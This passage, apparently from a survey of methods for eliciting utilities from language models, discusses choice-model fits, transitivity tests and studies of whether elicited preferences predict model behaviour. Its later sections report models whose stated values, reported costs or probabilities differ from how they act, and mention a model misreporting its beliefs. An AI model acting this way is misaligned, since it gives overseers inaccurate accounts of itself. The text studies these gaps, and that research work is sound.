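The equivalence is exact, but it is weak evidence of preferences, because any set of positive probabilities fits a logit formula if the analyst uses their logarithms as utilities. A model that chose options by alphabetical order would fit the formula as well as one that weighed their consequences. The scores are useful as utilities only if each option's score stays the same when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter, and most of Buchanan and Foster's experiments test whether it does.

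The study used seven models with public weights, whose scores could be read directly, and five proprietary models. All twelve answered without reasoning first. The table gives three of the measures for eight of the models.

| Model | Probability of an answer outside the menu | Average share of the less favoured label when both portfolios are identical | Factor by which a clearly worse third portfolio changes the odds |
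|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 42% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 13% | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 40% | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 15 |
| Qwen 3 14B | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.5% | 5.6 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3.6% | under 0.1% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.5 |

The first measure is the total probability of all tokens other than the permitted labels. Analysts usually ignore these tokens and rescale the rest, so that 50% for "A" and 25% for "B" become 67% and 33%. This is harmless if the other tokens are only formatting, such as an asterisk before the letter. If they begin a refusal or the word "neither", rescaling discards the answer that the forced choice was meant to prevent.

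The second measure should be 50%, since two identical portfolios differ only in label and position. Only two models in the table come close to that. Most of the others choose the same label almost every time. Some of these rarely answer outside the menu, so a model can evidently follow the instructions and still favor one label or position.

The last column tests independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the first two, and measured how much the odds between those two changed. They report an index that equals 1 when the odds stay the same, and the table converts its average into a factor. GPT-4o's factor of 5.6 would turn even odds into a probability of 85%. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the odds from repeated answers, so chance variation in those answers also counts as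 a change.

Comparing the models by this column can be misleading, because the same change in utility changes the odds more when choices are less noisy. Gemma 4's factor of 15 is a change of 2.7 in log-odds, or about 1.8 units of utility after dividing by its κ of 1.48. Llama 3.1 8B's factor is only 1.2, mostly because its choices are close to random. Its κ is 0.039, so that factor corresponds to a change of about 4 units of utility.

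The layout of the question also mattered more than the correlations from the 500 outcomes suggest. When Buchanan and Foster presented the portfolios in a compact table instead of sentences, Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to almost zero (0.0002). If it has to choose between a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 40%, the fitted utilities give the riskier portfolio a 43% chance with sentences and a 53% chance with the table, so the preferred portfolio changes. Gemma 4's estimated risk aversion stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. An analyst should therefore repeat the elicitation with at least one other layout before relying on the weights.

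In a final experiment, the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow specified utility functions, then elicited the utilities again using new pairs of portfolios. The estimate of c was 0.00456 for a copy trained with c = 0.0045 and 0.000087 for one trained with c = 0.0001. Elicitation can therefore recover a utility function accurately when a model's choices follow one. The training also nearly eliminated the label bias, because its targets included equal treatment of identical portfolios.

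## Testing whether the elicited utilities are coherent

Suppose a language model chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and C over A 60% of the time, with the same number of answers for each pair. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking of the options agrees with all of them. A Bradley–Terry fit with β = 1 still returns utilities of 0.405 for A, 0.405 for B and 0 for C.

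| Pair | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% |
| B over C | 80% | 60% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

All three fitted shares are 20 percentage points too low. Maximum likelihood matches each option's total number of wins, and A and B win equally often overall (A wins 70% of the time against B and 40% against C, while B wins 30% against A and 80% against C). An analyst who looks only at the utilities can't see the cycle, and would forecast a choice among all three options at 37.5% for A, 37.5% for B and 25% for C.

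A set of answers is coherent if one utility function fits it, apart from the noise the model allows. Some kinds of noise can produce cycles, but no random utility model can produce this cycle. In any ranking of three options, at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" are true. A random utility model draws a ranking each time, so the probabilities of the three statements can't add up to more than 2, but here they add up to 2.1.

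This limit is called the triangle inequality, and papers usually write it as

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

In the example, the left side is 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.1.

The limit applies to the true probabilities, and observed shares can exceed it by chance. With 20 answers per pair, the sum of 2.1 has a standard error of about 0.17, so it is no evidence against a random utility model. The analyst would need about 240 answers per pair for an excess of 0.1 to equal two standard errors.

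### Which model implies which condition

Researchers use two other conditions on sets of three options. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. If both hold, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

If each option's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution, the choice probabilities satisfy strong transitivity. The chance that one option beats another then depends only on their utility gap, and it never falls as the gap grows. If A has the highest utility and C the lowest, the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the other two gaps, so A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Logit models satisfy this condition, and so do Thurstonian models with equal variances and no correlation.

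With unequal variances, a Thurstonian model can violate strong transitivity. For example, suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −0.1, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. A beats B almost every time (probability 1.00 after rounding), and B beats C 51% of the time. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C almost every time too, but C's utility varies so much that A wins only 64% of the time. The model still satisfies weak transitivity, and so rules out cycles, because with normal noise the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time.

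Other kinds of noise can break weak transitivity. Suppose someone holds the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each a third of the time. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Each option in the cycle A, B, C, A is therefore chosen over the next with probability 2/3, even though each ranking is consistent. This is still a random utility model, and the three probabilities add up to exactly 2.

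| Model | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, one distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal noise, unequal variances | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Any mixture of rankings | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Choices can also satisfy weak transitivity without fitting any random utility model. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who always takes A over B and B over C, but takes A over C only half the time. These choices contain no cycle, but the probabilities of taking A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and a random utility model allows at most 2. No such model fits because someone who always ranks A above B and B above C must always rank A above C.

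For up to five options, the triangle inequality is the only restriction that random utility models place on pairwise choices. With six or more options, pairwise choices must satisfy further restrictions. Choices from menus of three or more options must also satisfy regularity.

### Cycles in language models' choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, mostly from 2024, on their 500 outcomes. They drew sets of three outcomes at random and measured how often the preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest ones. Random answers would give 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns of three answers are cycles.

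A low cycle rate is evidence only for weak transitivity. It is also easier to achieve on a list this varied, because three randomly drawn outcomes will seldom be close in utility. The researchers found that a fitted utility function predicted preferences more accurately for the larger models. But they scored only whether the function predicted the preferred outcome, so a prediction of 55% counted as correct when the true figure was 95%. An analyst who needs choice probabilities can't rely on that score.

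Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used options that are much closer together. They took five sets of five gambles from experiments on people. In one set, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with each step giving up 25 cents for a slightly better chance of winning. They had ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between every pair, presenting each pair in both orders and writing the chances and prizes in six ways.

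For each combination of language model, gamble set and format, Bayes factors compared two hypotheses with a baseline that allows any choice probabilities. The hypotheses were weak transitivity and a mixture of rankings, which is equivalent to a random utility model. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Of the 600 Bayes factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence against a hypothesis, ten against the mixture and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

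However, a model can pass these tests without having any preferences. If it answers at random, every probability is 50% and the sum for three options is 1.5, well within the limit. If it always picks the first gamble, averaging the two orders also gives 50%. The base models, which had no such further training, consistently favoured the mixture, which is what random or position-driven answers would produce. The experiment therefore found that strong evidence of incoherence was rare, but it is weaker evidence that the models had utilities for the gambles.

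Cycles are also rare when the options have simple numerical descriptions. When Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between portfolios, all of them scored between 0.957 and 1 on an index of transitivity, where 1 is perfect. Moving a portfolio or adding a worse one left the models' rankings relatively stable but changed the strength of their preferences. Utilities that pass a test for cycles can therefore still give unreliable choice probabilities.

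### Tests of a single ordering

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the stricter condition, strong transitivity. Seven models with public weights compared every pair in each of four 50-item lists, choosing which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings of the question and both orders of the options, and labeled the options with random letters.

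For each set of three items, they measured how far the probability of choosing A over C fell short of the larger of the other two probabilities. Some shortfalls will occur by chance. To find out how many, they needed a model with a single ordering but no assumption about the shape of the noise:

1. Calculate each item's average share of wins against all the others, and use it in place of the unknown utility.
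2. Fit the best non-decreasing curve from differences in this average to choice probabilities.
3. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve and measure their shortfalls.

The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. They remained larger when the researchers looked at each wording and order separately, so averaging over prompts doesn't explain the excess. But its size varied greatly, and was typically 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, 1.2 points for GPT-OSS 20B on the jokes, and only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on the cities. An excess of 0.02 points would hardly affect a forecast, and it might come from the first step of the test, which uses average win shares as an approximate substitute for utilities.

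Strong transitivity holds only for the narrower class of random utility models that Chawla and colleagues define, in which the noise terms are independent and share one distribution. They write that it holds for all random utility models, including Thurstone's. As an example, they cite the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, but it gives each outcome its own variance and so doesn't belong to that class.

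Their result therefore rules out a single utility for each item combined with a single curve that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities, but not unequal variances, correlated noise or mixtures of rankings. The model they propose instead is itself a random utility model, with up to five sets of utilities. For each comparison, it draws one set, then either chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula or, with some probability, tosses a coin.

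In one of their examples, however, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Independent normal noise can't produce this cycle, whatever the variances. A mixture could, as long as the three probabilities sum to at most 2.

The researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and fitted the models to the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single set of utilities did. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

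The separate orderings sometimes have a clear meaning. Human answers to the moral dilemmas split into three groups. The largest (59%) spared children and pregnant women, and the second largest (26%) spared doctors and executives. Other orderings look more like confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main one. A mixture of utilities elicited for a regulator could likewise reflect two real sides of her character or two mistaken ideas about her.

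A mixture doesn't explain all of the incoherence either. For Gemma 4 31B's moral choices and OLMo 3 7B's half-lives, the fit found only one ordering, yet strong transitivity failed by 3.3 and 7.7 points more, respectively, than the simulations predicted. A model that adds coin tosses to one ordering still satisfies strong transitivity, so it can't account for the excess failures.

### A test with seven moral values

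Wasson and colleagues tested both weak transitivity and the general random utility model. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, compared pairs of short scenes and chose the morally worse one in each pair. Each scene violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers presented six groups of scenes, from more to less severe, in two orders each, which gave 60 sets of 21 pairwise choices across the five models.

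The researchers read the probabilities from the models' first tokens, with reasoning turned off. Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak transitivity. The model followed one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets, and only 13 sets fitted any random utility model. GPT-5.2 did best on the first two tests, with 10 and 6 of its 12 sets passing, and tied with DeepSeek on the third, with 5 each. None of the sets from Gemini or Llama 4 fitted a random utility model.

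These results don't show how large the violations were. Seven principles form 35 sets of three, and a failure in any one of them is enough to reject a random utility model for all seven principles. When a model is nearly certain of its answers, the failure can be tiny. Suppose it chooses A over B and B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 97% of the time. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.03 = 2.01. This is just above the limit of 2, so no random utility model fits exactly, but there is little doubt that the model prefers A to C.

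Presentation order is a more serious problem for an analyst. Reversing the order of the scenes changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group of scenes, Grok ranked harm to people's physical well-being as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over the 12 sets, which hid all of this. On average, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the general random utility model, including Gemini, even though none of its separate sets did. The four averaged rankings were nearly the same. Physical harm ranked worst and disloyalty least bad, as they did for most people in an earlier experiment. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

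### Improving an option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes is weak evidence of values, because such fits are easy to obtain. So they tested whether the utilities extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three better and three worse versions of each. After checking the results, they kept 100 sets, each containing an original outcome and its six variants. The tested model compared every outcome in these sets with 30 fixed statements. If the model is coherent, it should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

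The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models passed this test on all seven steps.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest was less coherent than the mid-sized one. This counts against the idea that coherence rises steadily with scale, although three models from one family are a small sample.

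The test is strict, because one dip between neighbouring steps makes the ladder fail. If dips occurred independently, a 5% chance of one at each of the six steps would lower the pass rate to 74%, and a 14% chance would lower it to about 41%. The paper describes a failure as preferring A to B and an improved A to A, but preferring B to the improved A. However, a fall in the win rate from 50% to 48% also counts as a failure, even though it needn't involve such a cycle.

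A dip does not rule out every random utility model either. In the earlier Thurstonian example, an option with a higher mean can win less often because its utility varies more. Similarly, a model's utility for a larger improvement might have a higher mean but also vary more, because the improvement is harder to judge. Even so, failure rates this high should concern an analyst who expects utilities to predict how choices change when an option improves.

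### Choices between gambles

A model can rank guaranteed outcomes consistently and still treat gambles inconsistently. Utilities fitted to choice frequencies may not predict how the model values gambles, so an analyst who plans to calculate expected utilities has to test separately whether they do.

Suppose the fitted utilities are 2 for approval and 0 for rejection. The analyst adds a gamble with an even chance of approval or rejection to the list of options, asks the model to compare it with the others, and fits the utilities again. If approval and rejection still have utilities of 2 and 0, the gamble's utility should be 1 if the model follows expected utility. A fitted value of 1.4 would be an error of 0.4.

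Mazeika and colleagues ran this test on explicit gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and found that the average error fell as models became more capable. It also fell for outcomes whose probabilities the model had to estimate. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

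*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested the underlying axioms one at a time. Its test of independence checks whether mixing two gambles with the same third gamble reverses a model's preference between them. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, the study found widespread violations of the axioms, which became much less common when models used more reasoning tokens. But the independence test instructed models to maximise money, so passing it shows that a model can apply a given goal consistently, not that it has consistent utilities of its own.

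Expected utility also depends on beliefs, and a model's stated probabilities may not match the ones its choices imply. Andrews cites a study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated beliefs did not fully explain their decisions. An analyst who elicits beliefs and utilities separately could therefore get the expected utilities wrong even if each set of answers were coherent.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

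Much of the disagreement comes from different ways of counting. The 1% cycle rate is the share of three-option sets that form a cycle, whereas Wasson and colleagues counted the seven-option lists that contain at least one, and found 24 of 60, or 40%. Each list contains 35 sets of three, so if each set had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 30% of lists would contain at least one. This calculation probably makes the two results look too similar, because cycles cluster. For example, the averaged answers of Llama 4, the only model that failed on average, contained 11 cycles.

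The studies also tested different conditions. Choices without cycles can violate strong transitivity, so Mazeika and colleagues' low cycle rates are compatible with Chawla and colleagues' rejection of a single ordering. That rejection is also compatible with a random utility model. Only Wasson and colleagues' test and the mixture test on the Llama models directly check whether choices fit such a model. Their results differ greatly, but one used exact probabilities for seven moral principles and the other used 20 sampled answers per pair for gambles, too few to detect small violations easily.

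How the analyst handles presentation order also matters. Mazeika and colleagues and Song and colleagues combined both orders, while Wasson and colleagues tested them separately. If the analyst combines the orders, a model that always picks the first option satisfies every condition. With a single order, that model's result depends on how she lists the pairs. If she asks about A or B, B or C, and A or C, the model ranks A first, B second and C third. Its answers form a cycle if she lists the last pair as C or A.

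The right way to treat order effects depends on whose choice is being forecast. The order of the options in a prompt has no bearing on a human regulator's utilities, so an analyst who uses a language model to estimate them should combine the results from both orders. If the model itself will make the choice, it will be given the options in one order, and utilities averaged over both orders may not describe its likely choice in either one.

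Finally, the options and models differed. Models rank portfolios and very unequal outcomes more consistently than moral violations, perhaps because moral violations differ in several ways at once. Newer models and models that reason before answering may do better, but the GPT-5.4 results show that a larger model isn't always more coherent. An analyst should test the model she plans to use on options like the ones in her forecast.

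### What to do about incoherent answers

The first remedy is to fit a mixture of several sets of utilities instead of a single set, which suits cases where several orderings predict held-out answers better than one. But pairwise answers may not determine the mixture. Suppose a language model answering for the regulator splits evenly on every pair drawn from approval, conditions and rejection. At least two mixtures would produce these answers. The model may use two opposite rankings equally often (approval, conditions, rejection and the reverse), in which case it would never choose conditions from the full list. Or it may use all six possible rankings equally often, and choose conditions a third of the time.

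A fitted mixture resolves this only through its assumptions about the shape of the noise and the number of orderings. In Chawla and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-R1 14B appeared to use the equivalent of 4.9 orderings for the moral dilemmas, close to the mixture's maximum of five. Their simulations also recovered five orderings less accurately than four or fewer. The analyst can avoid much of this uncertainty by also asking the language model to choose from the full list and comparing those choices with the mixture's forecast.

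Adding a lapse rate helps account for the model's occasional wrong answers to easy questions. Lapses move all the probabilities towards one half in the same proportion. With lapse rate ℓ, three probabilities that added up to S add up to (1 − ℓ)S + 1.5ℓ. If S was 2 or less, the new sum can't exceed 2. Lapses also can't create a cycle or a violation of strong transitivity, because they leave the order of the probabilities unchanged. A lapse rate therefore can't account for the opening example or the failures of a single ordering.

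Andrews proposes training models to be more coherent by penalising violations of axioms. He uses representation theorems, which show that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some utility function, set of probabilities, or both could have produced them. A penalty based on such a theorem is zero exactly when the answers are coherent in that sense, and it can be calculated without people judging which answers are right.

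His simplest penalty applies to stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a plant will have an accident and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone who bets against both statements at those odds, with equal stakes, is certain to profit because the probabilities add up to 110%. The penalty is the highest guaranteed profit per unit staked, here 0.05.

A second penalty applies when a model repeatedly divides a budget among goods. Suppose it has $100 each time. At one set of prices it buys bundle X when bundle Y would have cost $90, and at another it buys Y when X would have cost $95. Each choice implies that the chosen bundle is at least as good as the other, yet the model could have bought the other for less. The contradiction disappears if the analyst ignores comparisons in which the alternative would have cost at least 95% of the budget. The model's efficiency index is then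 0.95, and the penalty is 1 minus the index, or 0.05. Andrews notes that in rare cases the index is 1 despite a contradiction, but choosing prices at random avoids this. A third penalty comes from testing beliefs and utilities together by having the model divide money among payments that depend on uncertain events.

*Revealed Rationality* is a proposal and doesn't report a model trained with these penalties. Related experiments that Andrews cites suggest that training can make models more coherent. Most analysts can't train the models they use, but they can calculate penalties as a diagnostic. For forced choices, the natural equivalent is the amount by which the sum of the three probabilities exceeds 2, which is 0.1 in the opening example. This amount also helps the analyst distinguish small violations from ones that matter.

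Penalising incoherence is risky when the model represents a person, because people can be incoherent too. If the regulator's choices depend on which options she compares, a model trained not to show that dependence will predict her choices less accurately.

The analyst can also forecast without a single utility function. If the options in her forecast form a large cycle, she can have the model choose from the complete list, in several orders and wordings, and use the share of choices each option receives as her forecast. These shares apply only to that list, so she can't use them to forecast what happens when an option changes. But in the opening example, the fitted utilities misstate every pair by 20 points, so their forecasts for a new list would have little support anyway. If only a few close comparisons are inconsistent, she can keep the utilities and treat the differences between those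 options as uncertain.

### Coherent answers can describe the wrong stakeholder

A language model that ranked options alphabetically would satisfy every transitivity condition, but its utilities wouldn't represent anyone's preferences. Andrews makes the same point about the expected utility axioms, which a model can satisfy even if its beliefs and goals are terrible. Wasson and colleagues call transitivity necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a model weighs moral values.

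Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow different attitudes to risk. The copies' coherence wouldn't help an analyst tell which one chose more like the regulator.

A model that knows less can give more coherent answers. For example, a model that knows only that regulators are cautious might rank every option by how cautious it seems. Its answers may fit one utility function better than those of a model that knows the regulator's record, including decisions that are hard to reconcile. Chawla and colleagues suggest that something like this happened with half-lives, where models with partial knowledge seemed to switch between several mistaken orderings, while some with less knowledge settled on a single uninformative one.

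Asking a model to play a role can also make it less coherent. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made their budget choices substantially less consistent with any utility function. A model that passes these tests when it answers for itself may fail them when it answers as the regulator, so the analyst has to repeat them with the regulator's description in the prompt. Even a perfect result would show only that the answers agree with one another.

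## Whether a model's elicited utilities predict its own choices

An analyst may want to forecast a language model's own decisions, such as how it would divide a budget among charities when acting as an agent. She can fit utilities to its answers about which outcomes it prefers, but these will predict its actions only if the same preferences govern its answers and its actions.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its choices in detailed situations. Forced choices between outcomes lie between the two, because the model chooses but nothing happens as a result. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists several studies in which models' stated values differed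 from their choices or actions.

Mazeika and colleagues ran an early test that was closer to action than a forced choice between "A" and "B". They let models respond in their own words and counted how often the response named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models of 2024 named that option more than 60% of the time.

This figure is hard to judge without knowing what rate the fitted model predicts. With utilities of 2, 1.5 and 0 and β = 1, the regulator takes her best option only 57% of the time, so a rate near 60% could mean that the utilities are exactly right, or that they are poor if the fitted model predicted 90%. Also, a free response to a question about preferences is an answer, not an action with consequences.

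### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to the forced choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four domains: lives saved among people of different religions, lives saved among people of different countries, lives saved among different animal species, and political policies.

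Across the 28 combinations of model and domain, the utilities correctly predicted the model's held-out forced choices 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time in every combination.

The researchers then had the models write essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models read each pair in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and judged which text was better. This produced 8,400 comparisons.

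The researchers also used this setup to test three other changes to the prompt. In separate tests, they added an appeal to work hard because the competition mattered, called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", and compared a harmful outcome with no outcome. The table shows how often the first version in each row won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
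|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred one | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort or no appeal | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a preferred outcome did so in none. The 95% confidence interval for the preferred outcome's average win rate is 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect remains possible. But even 53.6% corresponds to log-odds of only 0.14, compared with 1.20 for the appeal.

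Text length shows the same contrast. The appeal made essays 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer. A preferred outcome added 0.3 words to essays and 1.6 to incident reports.

The preferred outcome's win rate hardly changed with the size of the utility gap, which is evidence against the objection that the gaps were too small. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't raise the win rate either.

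A second objection is that how hard a writer tries depends on the disutility of effort as well as on the promised outcome. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. It is worthwhile if its disutility is less than 0.1u, where u is how much better the promised outcome is than nothing. If u is 10 for one outcome and 4 for another, the writer tries harder for the first only if the disutility is between 0.4 and 1. If effort has no disutility, the writer should do its best for both, since even the lower-ranked outcomes in three of the domains save lives.

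However, the appeal for effort produced better texts, so the models weren't already doing their best. Texts written for preferred outcomes also did no better than texts from the prompt without the appeal, winning 48.6% of the time. When Zhou and Ackerman compared promised outcomes with a competition that promised nothing, higher utilities again brought no clear improvement, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people made no difference.

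Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices aren't evidence of motives that affect behaviour elsewhere, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports this for the quality of writing. It is weaker evidence about an agent that has to decide which country gets the money, because such an agent needs no extra motivation to act on its ranking. Zhou and Ackerman report that a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched the donations they advised and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Neither result settles what the newest models do, since cost kept Zhou and Ackerman from testing the latest frontier models.

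### Reported costs and costs fitted to decisions

Another way to find a model's preferences is to fit utilities to its decisions and compare them with its stated values. Yamin and colleagues did this in May 2026 by fitting the logit model of medical decisions described earlier to four kinds of diagnosis. For each patient, they asked a language model for the probability of illness and, in a separate conversation, for its decision.

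They needed both answers because a decision alone doesn't reveal the costs behind it. A model may defer because it thinks illness is quite likely, or because it treats a missed illness as a disaster. If p is the reported probability of illness, the expected costs are

diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm,

rule out: p × cost of a missed illness,

defer: a fixed cost.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferral 0.5. If the probability of illness is p = 0.3, the expected losses are 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling out and 0.5 for deferring. A logit model with β = 1 gives these actions probabilities of 35%, 21% and 43%.

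The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use, in general and for particular patients. The models usually exaggerated the cost of a missed illness relative to a false alarm, which can change the predicted decision. At p = 0.03, if a missed illness has a cost of 4, ruling out has an expected cost of 0.12, the lowest of the available actions. If the model instead reports a cost of 20, the expected cost of ruling out is 0.6, and deferral appears to have a lower expected cost.

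The next table shows how often a model's decision had the lowest expected cost. The last column uses costs refitted after the researchers put the true probability of illness in the prompt.

| Model | Reported costs, general | Reported costs, for the patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
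| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the reported costs predicted its choices less accurately than guessing among the three actions, which would be right a third of the time. For Llama, the costs it reported for each patient predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted costs.

The comparison favours the fitted costs because they seem to have been scored on the same decisions used to fit them. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, so costs that always predict deferral would score well there without explaining much about how the model weighs errors. The results are strong evidence against relying on reported costs, but weaker evidence that the fitted costs would predict new decisions.

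A more demanding test used the fitted costs to predict the effect of a new prompt that told the model which costs to use. The researchers predicted how much the model's decisions would improve, as measured by the costs in the prompt. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs fitted to the decisions made after the instruction, but this was not a forecast because it relied on the decisions being predicted.

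When a model received the true probabilities instead, the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. The models had begun to act as if deferral were worse, relative to a wrong diagnosis, than before. An analyst who fitted utilities to choices made under the ordinary prompts would therefore have predicted the effect of better information badly, even though the instructions about what to value hadn't changed.

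### Whether reported beliefs fit the decisions

The fitted disutilities also depend on whether the model acts on the probability it reports. Suppose it reports a 30% chance of illness but acts as if the chance were 10%. With a disutility of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed illness, it would prefer ruling out to diagnosing. An analyst who believed the 30% would conclude that the disutility of a missed illness is less than 2.33, since 0.3 × 2.33 ≈ 0.7, the expected disutility of diagnosing.

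Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, had tested this in February on the same four medical tasks and the same models. Their first condition is that a model's decision should reveal nothing about the patient beyond what its reported probability already contains. If, among patients to whom a model gives a 40% chance of illness, those it diagnoses as ill are ill more often than the rest, the model used information that the 40% left out.

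All 16 combinations of model and task failed this condition, though to different degrees. Predicting the patient's true condition from both the decision and the reported probability, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the error by 5 or 6% on average for DeepSeek R1 and the two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

The second condition is that a higher reported probability should move the model's choices towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Nine combinations clearly met this condition. The results for six others were compatible with no movement between some levels of probability, and Llama's decisions about fever moved in the opposite direction.

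Researchers can run these tests without knowing the model's utilities or assuming logit noise. The tests apply to anyone who maximises expected utility minus a convex cost of choosing, a class that includes every ordinary random utility model. But passing them wouldn't prove that a model believes what it reports. A model that reported random probabilities and acted at random would meet the first condition, and one that misreported skilfully enough could meet both.

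In the later study, adding random noise of about 10% to the reported probabilities changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. This suggests that random errors in reporting have little effect on the fitted costs. The test doesn't cover a model that consistently reports a higher risk than the one it acts on, as in the example above.

### Measuring sensitivity to expected utility

A model may fail to act on its utilities because it chooses badly, even if the utilities are correct. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) uses a single number, α, to try to measure how well a model chooses. α is the same parameter as the precision β, applied to expected utilities scaled so that the worst consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1.

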